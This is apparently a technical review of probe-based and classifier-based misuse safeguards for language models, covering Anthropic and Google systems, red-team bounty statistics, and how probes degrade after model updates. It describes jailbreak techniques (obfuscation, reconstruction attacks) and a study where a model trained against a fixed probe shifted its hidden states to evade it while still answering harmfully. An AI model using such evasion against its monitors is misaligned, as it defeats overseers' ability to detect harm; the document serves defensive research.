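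Some errors seem specific to probes. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a workshop paper, reports that a typo sharply changes the hidden state at the misspelled token, although the model still responds fluently. The change fades within a few tokens, so a probe that reads a single position can fail at the typo and work again soon after. The paper cites an estimate that more than 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. A separate classifier computes its own hidden states, so it won't necessarily fail on the same text. A probe that averages over many tokens, like Anthropic's, should also be less sensitive to a single typo.

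Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its public summary, that an attacker can trick the model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. The correlation and ensemble results don't test this claim. The Gemini results in the previous section are evidence against it for one kind of attack, because narrative rewrites raised the probe's miss rate far more than prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

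Low error correlation on this fixed set of attacks also doesn't guarantee low correlation on new ones. An attacker who faces both the attached head and the separate classifier will keep trying until a prompt gets past both. If their errors are independent, as in the left half of the table above, only 40 attacks in 1,000 succeed. But once the attacker has found a successful prompt and can reuse it for other questions, the low average overlap no longer offers much protection.

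### The system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's production system checks every exchange with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 processes the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when the final logit is above 0. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −2, the final logit is +0.2 and the system refuses. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the final logit is −0.25 and the response continues. In an escalated case, the probe or the classifier decides the outcome only if its logit is large enough to outweigh the other's.

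In a cascade, a separate classifier helps mainly by removing false positives. It can't correct the first stage's misses, because it only runs on exchanges that the first stage escalates. The provider can only reduce those misses by lowering the probe's threshold, which is practical because escalation doesn't interrupt the user. In the bell-curve example, one classifier missed 18% of harmful exchanges when it flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. If it escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges instead, it misses less than 1% of harmful ones. The second stage then has to clear nearly all of those escalated harmless exchanges.

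The Haiku classifier processes the prompt and the response together because attackers had found ways around Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers, one of which checked only the response. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker prompts the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with terms such as "food flavorings", so the response looks harmless on its own. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters parts of a harmful question through a long piece of code in the prompt and asks the model to assemble and answer it.

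Such attacks can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. The team thinks attackers could probably find versions that do less damage. A head that scores the response has the context it needs to detect these attacks, because each response token's hidden state already depends on the prompt. A separate classifier has to process the prompt as well to get the same context.

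### Refusals on real traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They call this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 queries it received.

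Anthropic presents the probe system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% reduction from the 2025 system's 0.38%. But a later version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade of two separate classifiers that preceded the probe refused 0.036%. The probe system's rate is about 40% higher than that cascade's, though the figures come from different periods and different guarded models, so they don't show that the probe caused the increase. Most of the improvement since 2025 came before Anthropic added the probe.

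### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The red-teamers tried to find a universal jailbreak for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered them up to $35,000 and gave them practice questions with the scoring criteria. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

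The red-teamers found one such vulnerability in the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. No attack answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. If vulnerabilities turn up at random with an expected number $\lambda$, the probability of finding at most one is $e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$, which is 2.5% at $\lambda = 5.57$. The probability of finding at least one is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, which is 2.5% at $\lambda = 0.025$. These two values are the ends of a 95% interval for $\lambda$. Dividing them by 198,000 attempts gives a range from about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million attempts. The table applies the same method to all four systems the team tested.

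| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32 |
| Two separate classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–21 |
| Probe, then ensemble | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The production system has the lowest observed rate, but its interval contains the whole interval of the preceding cascade. A direct comparison gives the same answer. The two systems had six vulnerabilities in 767,000 attempts, and the production system received 25.8% of those attempts. If both had the same true rate, the probability that at most one of the six would fall to the production system is

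$$0.742^6 + 6 \times 0.258 \times 0.742^5 = 0.51$$

A result this favourable would therefore occur about half the time even if the probe and ensemble had made no difference. The data are consistent with either a real improvement or a system somewhat worse than the one it replaced.

The calculation is also generous because it treats every attempt as independent. A red-teamer may refine one idea over hundreds of attempts. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

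The team also reports that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours. That system had only one vulnerability, so its minimum is the time taken to find that one. The preceding cascade had five vulnerabilities, with a mean discovery time of 33 hours, and the shortest of five times will usually be well below their mean.

A bounty programme can also miss what more determined attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the preceding cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of a universal jailbreak for the production system is encouraging, but less so given that precedent.

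### The accuracy of the Gemini cascade

In Google DeepMind's two-threshold cascade, the probe's score alone determines the result in clear cases, where it falls outside the two thresholds. Between the thresholds, the result depends only on Gemini 2.5 Flash's output. In Anthropic's system, the probe can't refuse anything without the second stage, but its logit always counts in the final decision.

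In the main comparison by Kramár and colleagues, the cascade beat both the probe and Flash while sending about 8% of cases to Flash. With the weighted errors of the two classifiers, sending a random 8% to Flash would give

$$0.92 \times 2.64\% + 0.08 \times 2.04\% = 2.59\%$$

which is worse than Flash alone. The cascade's advantage must come from sending the cases on which the probe is likely to be wrong. The two classifiers also have to make partly different errors. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash raised the total error, because Flash began to overrule correct decisions by the probe.

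Most of the settings' error bars overlap, and the team advises caution in ranking them. Applying the team's formula to Flash's published error rates gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.4%. Much of that width comes from six false positives among 812 long harmless prompts, which the score weights heavily.

The intervals also measure different sources of uncertainty. The probe's interval shows how the result would vary with another 100 random seeds but doesn't account for the limited size of the test set, which is all that Flash's interval covers. The team combined the two for the cascade using the random-mixture formula above, which doesn't describe how the cascade selects cases. It also produced the cascade's results by trying thresholds on the test data, which it considers unproblematic because the search varied only one parameter. The claim that the cascade beats Flash is therefore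 plausible but not firmly established, though the large saving in compute doesn't depend on it.

Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage instead of the cheaper Flash gave worse results at every level of cost, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

### Before prefill, closed models and reuse

Some advantages of a separate classifier are unrelated to accuracy. Chen (2026) points out in *COGNIT-Guard* that an attached head can't check a prompt until the guarded model has started to process it. A separate classifier can reject the prompt before then. This saves little compute when nearly all prompts are harmless, but it helps a company that wants to stop certain text before sending it to an outside supplier.

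A company that uses a closed model through an API has no access to the hidden states, so it can't attach a head. Developers can still attach probes to their own closed models, as Anthropic and Google do. One separate classifier can also guard models from several developers, and it gives a prompt the same score whichever model will answer it.

A separate classifier that works from written instructions is also easier to update, because a provider can add a rule by editing the instructions, though the provider still has to test the result. McKenzie and colleagues note that probe developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, and may overlook an important one.

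COGNIT-Guard uses two separate classifiers in sequence. The first counts words and runs on an ordinary processor. If its confidence is below 0.70, a language model with 322 million parameters classifies the prompt on a Huawei AI chip. In a live test, the first classifier handled 123 of 130 prompts on its own, and the average delay was 42 milliseconds. Chen lists 45–90 milliseconds for attached heads, but labels this as prefill time, which the guarded model needs anyway for every prompt it answers.

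The larger of the two models reached 98.9% accuracy on 607 Chinese prompts about law and compliance, and flagged one of the 238 harmless ones. Before training on this subject, it had flagged 85 of them, often because a legitimate legal question contained an alarming word. The benchmark is Chen's own, and with only 238 harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.3%.

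A separate classifier that works with any model may still do poorly on some subjects. On 2,100 questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a broader Chinese safety test, training on legal prompts lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%. Mixing general examples into the training data raised it to 64–65%, which is still low.

### Which released models have probes

Developers seldom describe their safeguards in detail, so the public record is incomplete. Kramár and colleagues don't say which versions of Gemini Google has added probes to. Most of the other public statements are about Anthropic's models.

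According to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*, Anthropic introduced probes with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag possible misuse while the model writes its response. A third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 3*, reports that probes monitor that model for three categories of cyber activity. Anthropic also gives only vetted partners access to the model, so the probes are not the only safeguard.

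The security company NeuralTrust says that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses the same arrangement as Sonnet 4.5, in which a probe checks all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier. This account is less reliable than a statement from Anthropic, because NeuralTrust sells security products and compares its own approach to this design. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 system card that the model's cyber safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If NeuralTrust is right, Fable 5 probably has a probe too.

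The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic says on its transparency site that this model has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. NeuralTrust's description covers only the cyber safeguards of Opus 5, so it doesn't establish that the shared protections include a probe.

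## What happens to the head when the model is updated

Providers update their models often, and each update can make every head attached to the model less accurate. A head is trained on hidden states from one set of model weights. When the provider changes those weights, the same text produces different hidden states, but the head's own weights stay the same. A head that performs worse on the current model than on the earlier one is called stale. A stale head still returns a score for every token, so the provider has to test it to discover the problem.

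An update's effect on a probe's score depends on the direction in which it moves the hidden state, as well as the distance. Suppose a probe has the weights (1, 2) and the constant −3, and a harmful text gives the hidden state (2, 1.5). The score is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. If an update moves the hidden state to (4, 0.5), the score is still 2. If an update instead moves the hidden state to (1.5, 0.5), it moves half as far, but the score falls to −0.5 and the probe no longer flags the text at a threshold of 0.

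A layer's hidden state depends only on that layer and the ones before it, so retraining only layers 17 to 32 doesn't change what a probe on layer 16 receives for a given text. But post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can change the early layers too. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In both models with saved checkpoints from each training stage, the change in these judgements came from weights in the early layers.

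### Worse ranking and a misplaced threshold

An update can make a head worse at ranking harmful text above harmless text. It can also leave the ranking intact but shift the scores, so that the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-positive rate. If harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the false-positive rate at threshold $T$ is

$$F = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

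where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3.09 allows 0.1% false positives. The table assumes that harmful scores have the same spread and average 4 points higher, as in the previous section, and keeps the threshold at 3.09.

| Effect of the update | False-positive rate | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
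| None | 0.10% | 18% | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.48% | 8% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.02% | 34% | 0.998 |
| All scores grow by a factor of 1.2 | 0.50% | 8% | 0.998 |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 1 | 0.10% | 54% | 0.983 |

In the middle three rows, every score changes in the same way, so the scores keep their order and the AUROC stays the same. A new threshold would restore the original error rates. In the last row, the miss rate triples, although AUROC falls by only 0.015. The scores for harmful and harmless text have moved closer together, so the provider can catch more harmful text only by accepting more false positives.

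Strict thresholds are more sensitive to such shifts. A rise of 0.5 multiplies a false-positive rate of 5% by 2.5, a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8. In a cascade, the shift also increases compute use. If a probe's threshold escalates 5.5% of exchanges, the same rise would increase that to 13.6%, and the overhead in the earlier illustration would grow from about 1.5% to 3.5%. In an ensemble, the shift also changes the combined score.

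### Duan's benchmark

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Each probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The four tasks were to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes prompts, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording (called refusal-compliance).

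Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Three were LoRA adapters, trained for general instructions, for safety and for removing personal information. Three more merged the same adapters into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantised model.

Duan planned 2,880 test cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and random seed, with six layers and five seeds. Duan completed 2,520 of them. The other 360 needed quantised versions of Gemma that were not publicly available. All completed cells had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update as a failure.

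| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

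Across all forms of quantisation, 16 of 840 cells (1.9%) had a large drop. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the server applies that change. Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which may be why it also leaves the hidden states nearly unchanged.

The results also varied greatly between tasks.

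| Task | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false positives | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes prompts | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

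The personal-information probes were the most fragile, but the comparison isn't quite even because they started closest to the failure line and some of the adapters had specifically retrained how the model handles personal information. AUROC can also understate the damage. For the high-stakes probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, while the share of cases they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points.

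The percentages are less certain than the large number of cells makes them look, because cells from the same fine-tuned model share their weights and the five seeds used overlapping training examples. The QLoRA figure comes from one adapter on each of the two models, and the LoRA figures from three on each. Duan trained the safety adapter with three seeds and found similar damage each time, but the exact percentages could still differ considerably for other models or training data.

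In a smaller test with 12 cells, probes on responses lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes on prompts lost 0.030. If this difference holds more widely, heads that score responses during decoding need checking even more than heads that score prompts.

### Realigning the hidden states without labels

Fine-tuning often moves the information a probe needs without destroying it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment tries to recover it without labels. The provider runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new hidden state $h'$ as closely as possible to the old one, $h$. The old probe then scores the mapped state:

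$$z = w^\top A h' + b = (A^\top w)^\top h' + b$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe with weights $A^\top w$. The server can compute these weights once, so realignment adds no work per token.

If the provider fits $A$ by least squares, the new weights are the same as those from a regression that predicts the old probe's scores from the new hidden states. This kind of realignment therefore trains a new probe using the old probe's scores as labels. It needs no labeled data, but it also copies the old probe's mistakes.

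Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 were not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. On average, the repaired probes for harmful prompts and personal information returned to roughly their original AUROC. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on pairing the right hidden states.

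However, the standard for success was low: a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.68 and recovered to 0.71 would pass. The test covered only three updates and linear probes. Realignment also needs the old model, or saved hidden states from it, and can't restore information that the new model no longer represents. The experiment measured only AUROC, so it didn't show whether the old threshold still worked.

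### Thresholds that fail while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept both the probe and its threshold fixed when they replaced the model with a publicly released successor. They trained linear probes on hidden states averaged over the tokens of harmful and harmless prompts, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 main cases.

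The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria. The table shows eight of the cases.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
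| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first post-training stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training stage | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, chat models | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

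In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the prompts. In the last row, the probe flagged far fewer prompts and caught only half as many harmful ones as before. A provider that monitored only user complaints would notice the first problem but probably not the second.

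In the first part of the study, the threshold failed in eight of the nine cases that started from a base model. In the second part, which mostly covered updates between chat models, it failed in three of nine. This difference doesn't establish that later updates are safer, because the two parts also used different prompt formats, and Shire and Kim warn that they can't separate the effect of the format from that of the kind of update.

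The mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores can explain most of the changes in the false-positive rate. Shifting and stretching the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation predicted the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. Shifting alone did so in 73%. Predictions using both adjustments were less accurate in the cases that matter most, where the rate had changed noticeably, with 17 of 22 falling within a factor of 1.5.

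The type of fine-tuning data also mattered. On one Mistral model, adapters trained on safety data moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as an adapter trained on general instructions. The shift was already at its largest after 25 training steps, so the check is needed even after a short fine-tuning run. Each adapter was trained only once, and some test prompts appeared in one of the two safety datasets, though the other dataset gave a similar result.

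Shire and Kim also tested realignment with a regression map and with a map that only rotates or reflects the hidden states. Both kept the AUROC high, but it had hardly fallen before realignment. The regression map left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case, and the other map did so in 13 of 27 cases.

Regression may leave the threshold too high because its predictions usually vary less than the values they predict. If the realigned scores in the earlier example had only 90% of the original spread, a threshold of 3.09 would flag 0.03% of harmless text instead of 0.1%, and the probe would miss more harmful text. But Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Whatever the cause, a provider has to check the threshold after realigning a probe.

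### Probes that survive a rotation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested larger changes to the model. Four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each had two successors. One was a chat model from the same developer, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

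The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the unchanged probes moved by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts that the probes had not trained on. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so losses of a few hundredths in some models are still possible.

In theory, a rotation of this size should lower the probe's AUROC only slightly. If the scores of the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread and means $d$ standard deviations apart, then AUROC $= \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. Rotating the probe's direction by an angle $\theta$ reduces the separation to $d\cos\theta$, provided the hidden states of both groups have the same spread in every direction. A 30° rotation would then lower an AUROC of 0.90 ($d = 1.81$) to 0.87 ($d = 1.57$).

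On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores, as in the two-number example above. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor test of whether a probe still works.

Tsatsos also found problems with the default threshold. At that threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the same probes flagged 38–68% on the distilled models.

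### Portable probes

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, designed probes that can transfer between unrelated models. They chose a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and described each new text by the angles between its hidden state and those of the anchors. For example, a hidden state of (1, 0) is at 45° to an anchor at (1, 1) and at 90° to one at (0, 1). If a different model rotates all three vectors together, the angles stay the same. With 600 anchors, the probe receives 600 numbers regardless of the model's size.

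The main version joins the hidden states of all layers into one vector before measuring the angles. To use the probe on a new model, the provider runs the anchors through that model once and needs no labels. The method takes more compute per token than a linear probe. For the invented 32-layer model, comparing a token with 600 anchors takes about 157 million operations, or roughly 1% of the model's own compute.

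The table gives AUROC for detecting harmful responses, using labels from Llama Guard 3. The last three columns show models from families that were not used to train or choose the probes.

| Data | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model | On OLMo-3-7B | On Gemma-3-12B | On GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
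| ToxicChat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |

The anchored probes transferred fairly well among similar models but poorly to some new families. The BeaverTails figures for the new families are unreliable because those models gave few harmful responses. The failure was clearer when the probes had to predict whether a model's mathematical answers would be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 0.52, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.79. The model's activations therefore contained information about correctness that the transferred probe couldn't use.

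Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals and found that anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones. An anchored probe could therefore serve as a stopgap after an update, but a provider that still has labelled text will usually do better by training a new ordinary probe on the new model.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether a probe appears to survive a model update depends on the metric. Shire and Kim and Tsatsos both found that AUROC barely changed, along with evidence that the old threshold flagged more harmless text. The realignment results are also compatible, since Duan showed that realignment restores the ranking, while Shire and Kim showed that it often leaves the threshold in the wrong place.

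But the AUROC results still conflict. Duan found large drops in more than 40% of cells after small LoRA updates, while the other two studies found almost none after much heavier training. Shire and Kim's LoRA runs lowered AUROC by a median of only 0.009.

The choice of monitoring task explains only part of this. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the source of the most stable of Duan's four tasks. But Shire and Kim studied harmful prompts, for which Duan found 226 large drops. Quantisation caused at most 16 of these, so at least half of the 420 fine-tuning cells for this task had a large drop.

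The token position is a more likely cause. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while the other two studies averaged over several or all tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden state at the last token largely reflects whether the model is about to refuse, which fine-tuning can easily change. When Shire and Kim read the last token instead of averaging, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048. The same update had slightly raised AUROC when they averaged. They also chose the layer again for the last-token test, so the token position may not explain the whole difference.

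Layer choice probably contributes too. Duan combined results from six fixed layers, while the other two studies chose the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106. They report that ordinary probes in Bakker and Louizos's fine-tuning test lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average across layers, and they could not explain why their own losses were smaller. Testing both token positions at the same layers of the same fine-tuned models would help settle the question.

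None of these update tests covered attention probes or heads that take a maximum over tokens, which providers may prefer for long prompts. Shire and Kim tested a small neural network in place of the linear probe. Its false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of nine cases, compared with eight for the linear probe.

### Training the model against its own probe

A provider might use the head's score as a training signal, so that the model learns to produce responses the head classifies as harmless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this experiment on two open models, one whose refusals the researchers had removed and one that had never learned to refuse. Training penalised the model whenever a response token scored above −1, and a second penalty limited how far the model drifted from its original behaviour.

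When the probe stayed fixed, the model learned to move its hidden states to the probe's harmless side while still giving harmful answers. Suppose harmful responses score +2. The model can avoid the penalty by shifting its hidden states along the probe's direction to lower every score by 3 without changing the response, which would make the head useless as a guard.

Harmful answers became much less common when the probe was repeatedly updated as the model changed. The model often reinterpreted requests instead of refusing them. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken fajitas. A new probe trained on the updated model separated harmful from harmless text about as well as one trained on the original model.

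A provider that trains this way should therefore fit a new head afterwards and use that, rather than the training probe, as its production guard. The experiment covered only harmfulness and honesty in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so training might make the signal harder to detect in larger models.

Shire and Kim tested an attack in which someone who controlled the update trained the model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. For one of the three categories tested, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs. In those runs, the probe caught at least ten percentage points fewer harmful prompts in that category, while its overall AUROC and its scores on harmless prompts looked normal.

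### Numerical differences between serving set-ups

The numbers a head receives can also change slightly when the model's weights have not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server may add numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of requests at once.

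In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how batch size and number format affect 768 probes on three models. On prompts, changing these settings reversed 0.076% of the probes' decisions and never moved accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size reversed none of 201,960 decisions.

During decoding, 2.8% of decisions changed, mostly because the model wrote different text. A tiny rounding difference can change which token has the highest probability, and that choice affects every later token. With the common bfloat16 format, a quarter of the responses had diverged by the twentieth token when the batch size changed. At most 0.15% of decisions changed where the tokens still matched, compared with 12.9% where they had diverged.

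These probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so the results are weak evidence about a safety head with a very strict threshold. Shire and Kim tested a 1% false-positive rate and found that moving a Mistral model to a different type of processor changed that rate by less than 0.3% of its value. Rounding therefore seems a minor problem compared with a change in weights. A provider should still test any new number format, because one of Khatri's models produced values too large for the 16-bit format float16, which made most of its hidden states unusable.

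### Upkeep in order of cost

After an update, the provider can start with the cheapest step and stop once the head meets its targets again.

| Step | What the provider needs | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Revalidate | Stored harmless and harmful text | Finds the damage |
| Reset the threshold | Stored harmless text | Restores the false-positive rate |
| Realign | The same texts run through both models | Often restores the ranking |
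| Retrain on stored text | Labelled text | Fits the head to the new model |
| Collect new labels | New text and people or models to label it | Covers harms missing from the old data |

To revalidate the head, the provider runs stored text through the new model and counts errors at the old threshold. Checking AUROC alone isn't enough. In the first part of Shire and Kim's study, which covered many layers, an AUROC check found 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while counting flags on stored harmless prompts found 94%.

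Checking a strict false-positive target takes many harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, we expect one flag in 1,000 prompts and about 100 in 100,000, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Shire and Kim also estimated the change from the mean and spread of the harmless scores, using the bell-curve formula above. This method found 92% of the damaged cases with only 1,000 prompts. But they tested it at a 1% target, and real scores may not follow a bell curve closely enough for the method to work at much stricter targets.

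The provider should separately count how often the probe flags harmless prompts that sound alarming. In the Phi-3 update, the false-positive rate on ordinary test prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged more than twice as many of the safe XSTest prompts as before. The provider also needs to test harmful examples from each category, because an average can hide a failure to detect one category. A check of this kind detected every successful case of Shire and Kim's targeted attack, although they designed the check after seeing the attack's results.

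A company with many heads may want to choose which to test first. Duan trained a program to predict large drops from information available before the test, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When the program chose 30% of the cells for testing, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simple table of past averages did.

To reset the threshold, the provider scores the stored harmless prompts with the new model and chooses the value that flags the intended share. This brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases Shire and Kim tested. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection, however. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 40% before the update.

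The stored prompts must resemble real traffic, and attackers must not be able to change them. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Ten high-scoring harmful prompts hidden in the set would raise the threshold above the scores of almost all other harmful prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Unfiltered live traffic carries the same risk because it always contains some harmful prompts.

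If the ranking has worsened, the provider can try realignment and then reset the threshold again. If labelled text is available, retraining a linear probe may be just as easy, because both methods require running the new model over a set of texts. Retraining also avoids copying the old probe's errors. The provider should keep the labelled text itself, because hidden states saved from the old model can't train a head for the new one.

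Stored responses are less useful than stored prompts because the old model wrote them. The new model may phrase harmful answers differently or give answers that the old model could not. Only new labels can cover these cases, and they are also necessary when users find new kinds of jailbreak or the provider decides to block a new kind of content.

### Architecture changes, retrained branches and separate classifiers

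A new architecture rules out the simplest repairs. If the new model's hidden states have 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096, the old probe can't take them as input, so it produces no score to recalibrate. Even if the dimensions match, the probe may not work. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, but when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between them, the probes did no better than chance.

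A realignment map can in principle connect hidden states of different lengths, but Duan tested only updates that kept the architecture. Training a new head on the stored text is safer, and Ant Group did this when it adapted SingProbe to 29 models. In the meantime, the provider could use an anchored probe if it first tests the probe on labelled examples from the new model.

None of these studies tested a retrained branch. A branch made from the last layer of the invented model would receive hidden states from the updated layer 31, while its weights would still come from the old layer 32. The provider can reset its threshold in the usual way. Realigning the hidden states is harder, because the map has to be applied to every token before the copied layer processes it. The server can't merge the map into the branch's weights, since the layer normalises its input and also passes it on directly.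 Mapping would take about 17 million multiplications per token, or 8% of the work of running the copied layer. Copying the new model's last layer and retraining the copy therefore makes more sense.

A separate classifier avoids most of this upkeep because it reads only text. After an update to the guarded model, its old threshold still flags the same share of unchanged prompts, but the provider has to test the classifier on the new model's responses. Retraining the classifier may shift its scores, so the provider then has to reset the threshold as well.
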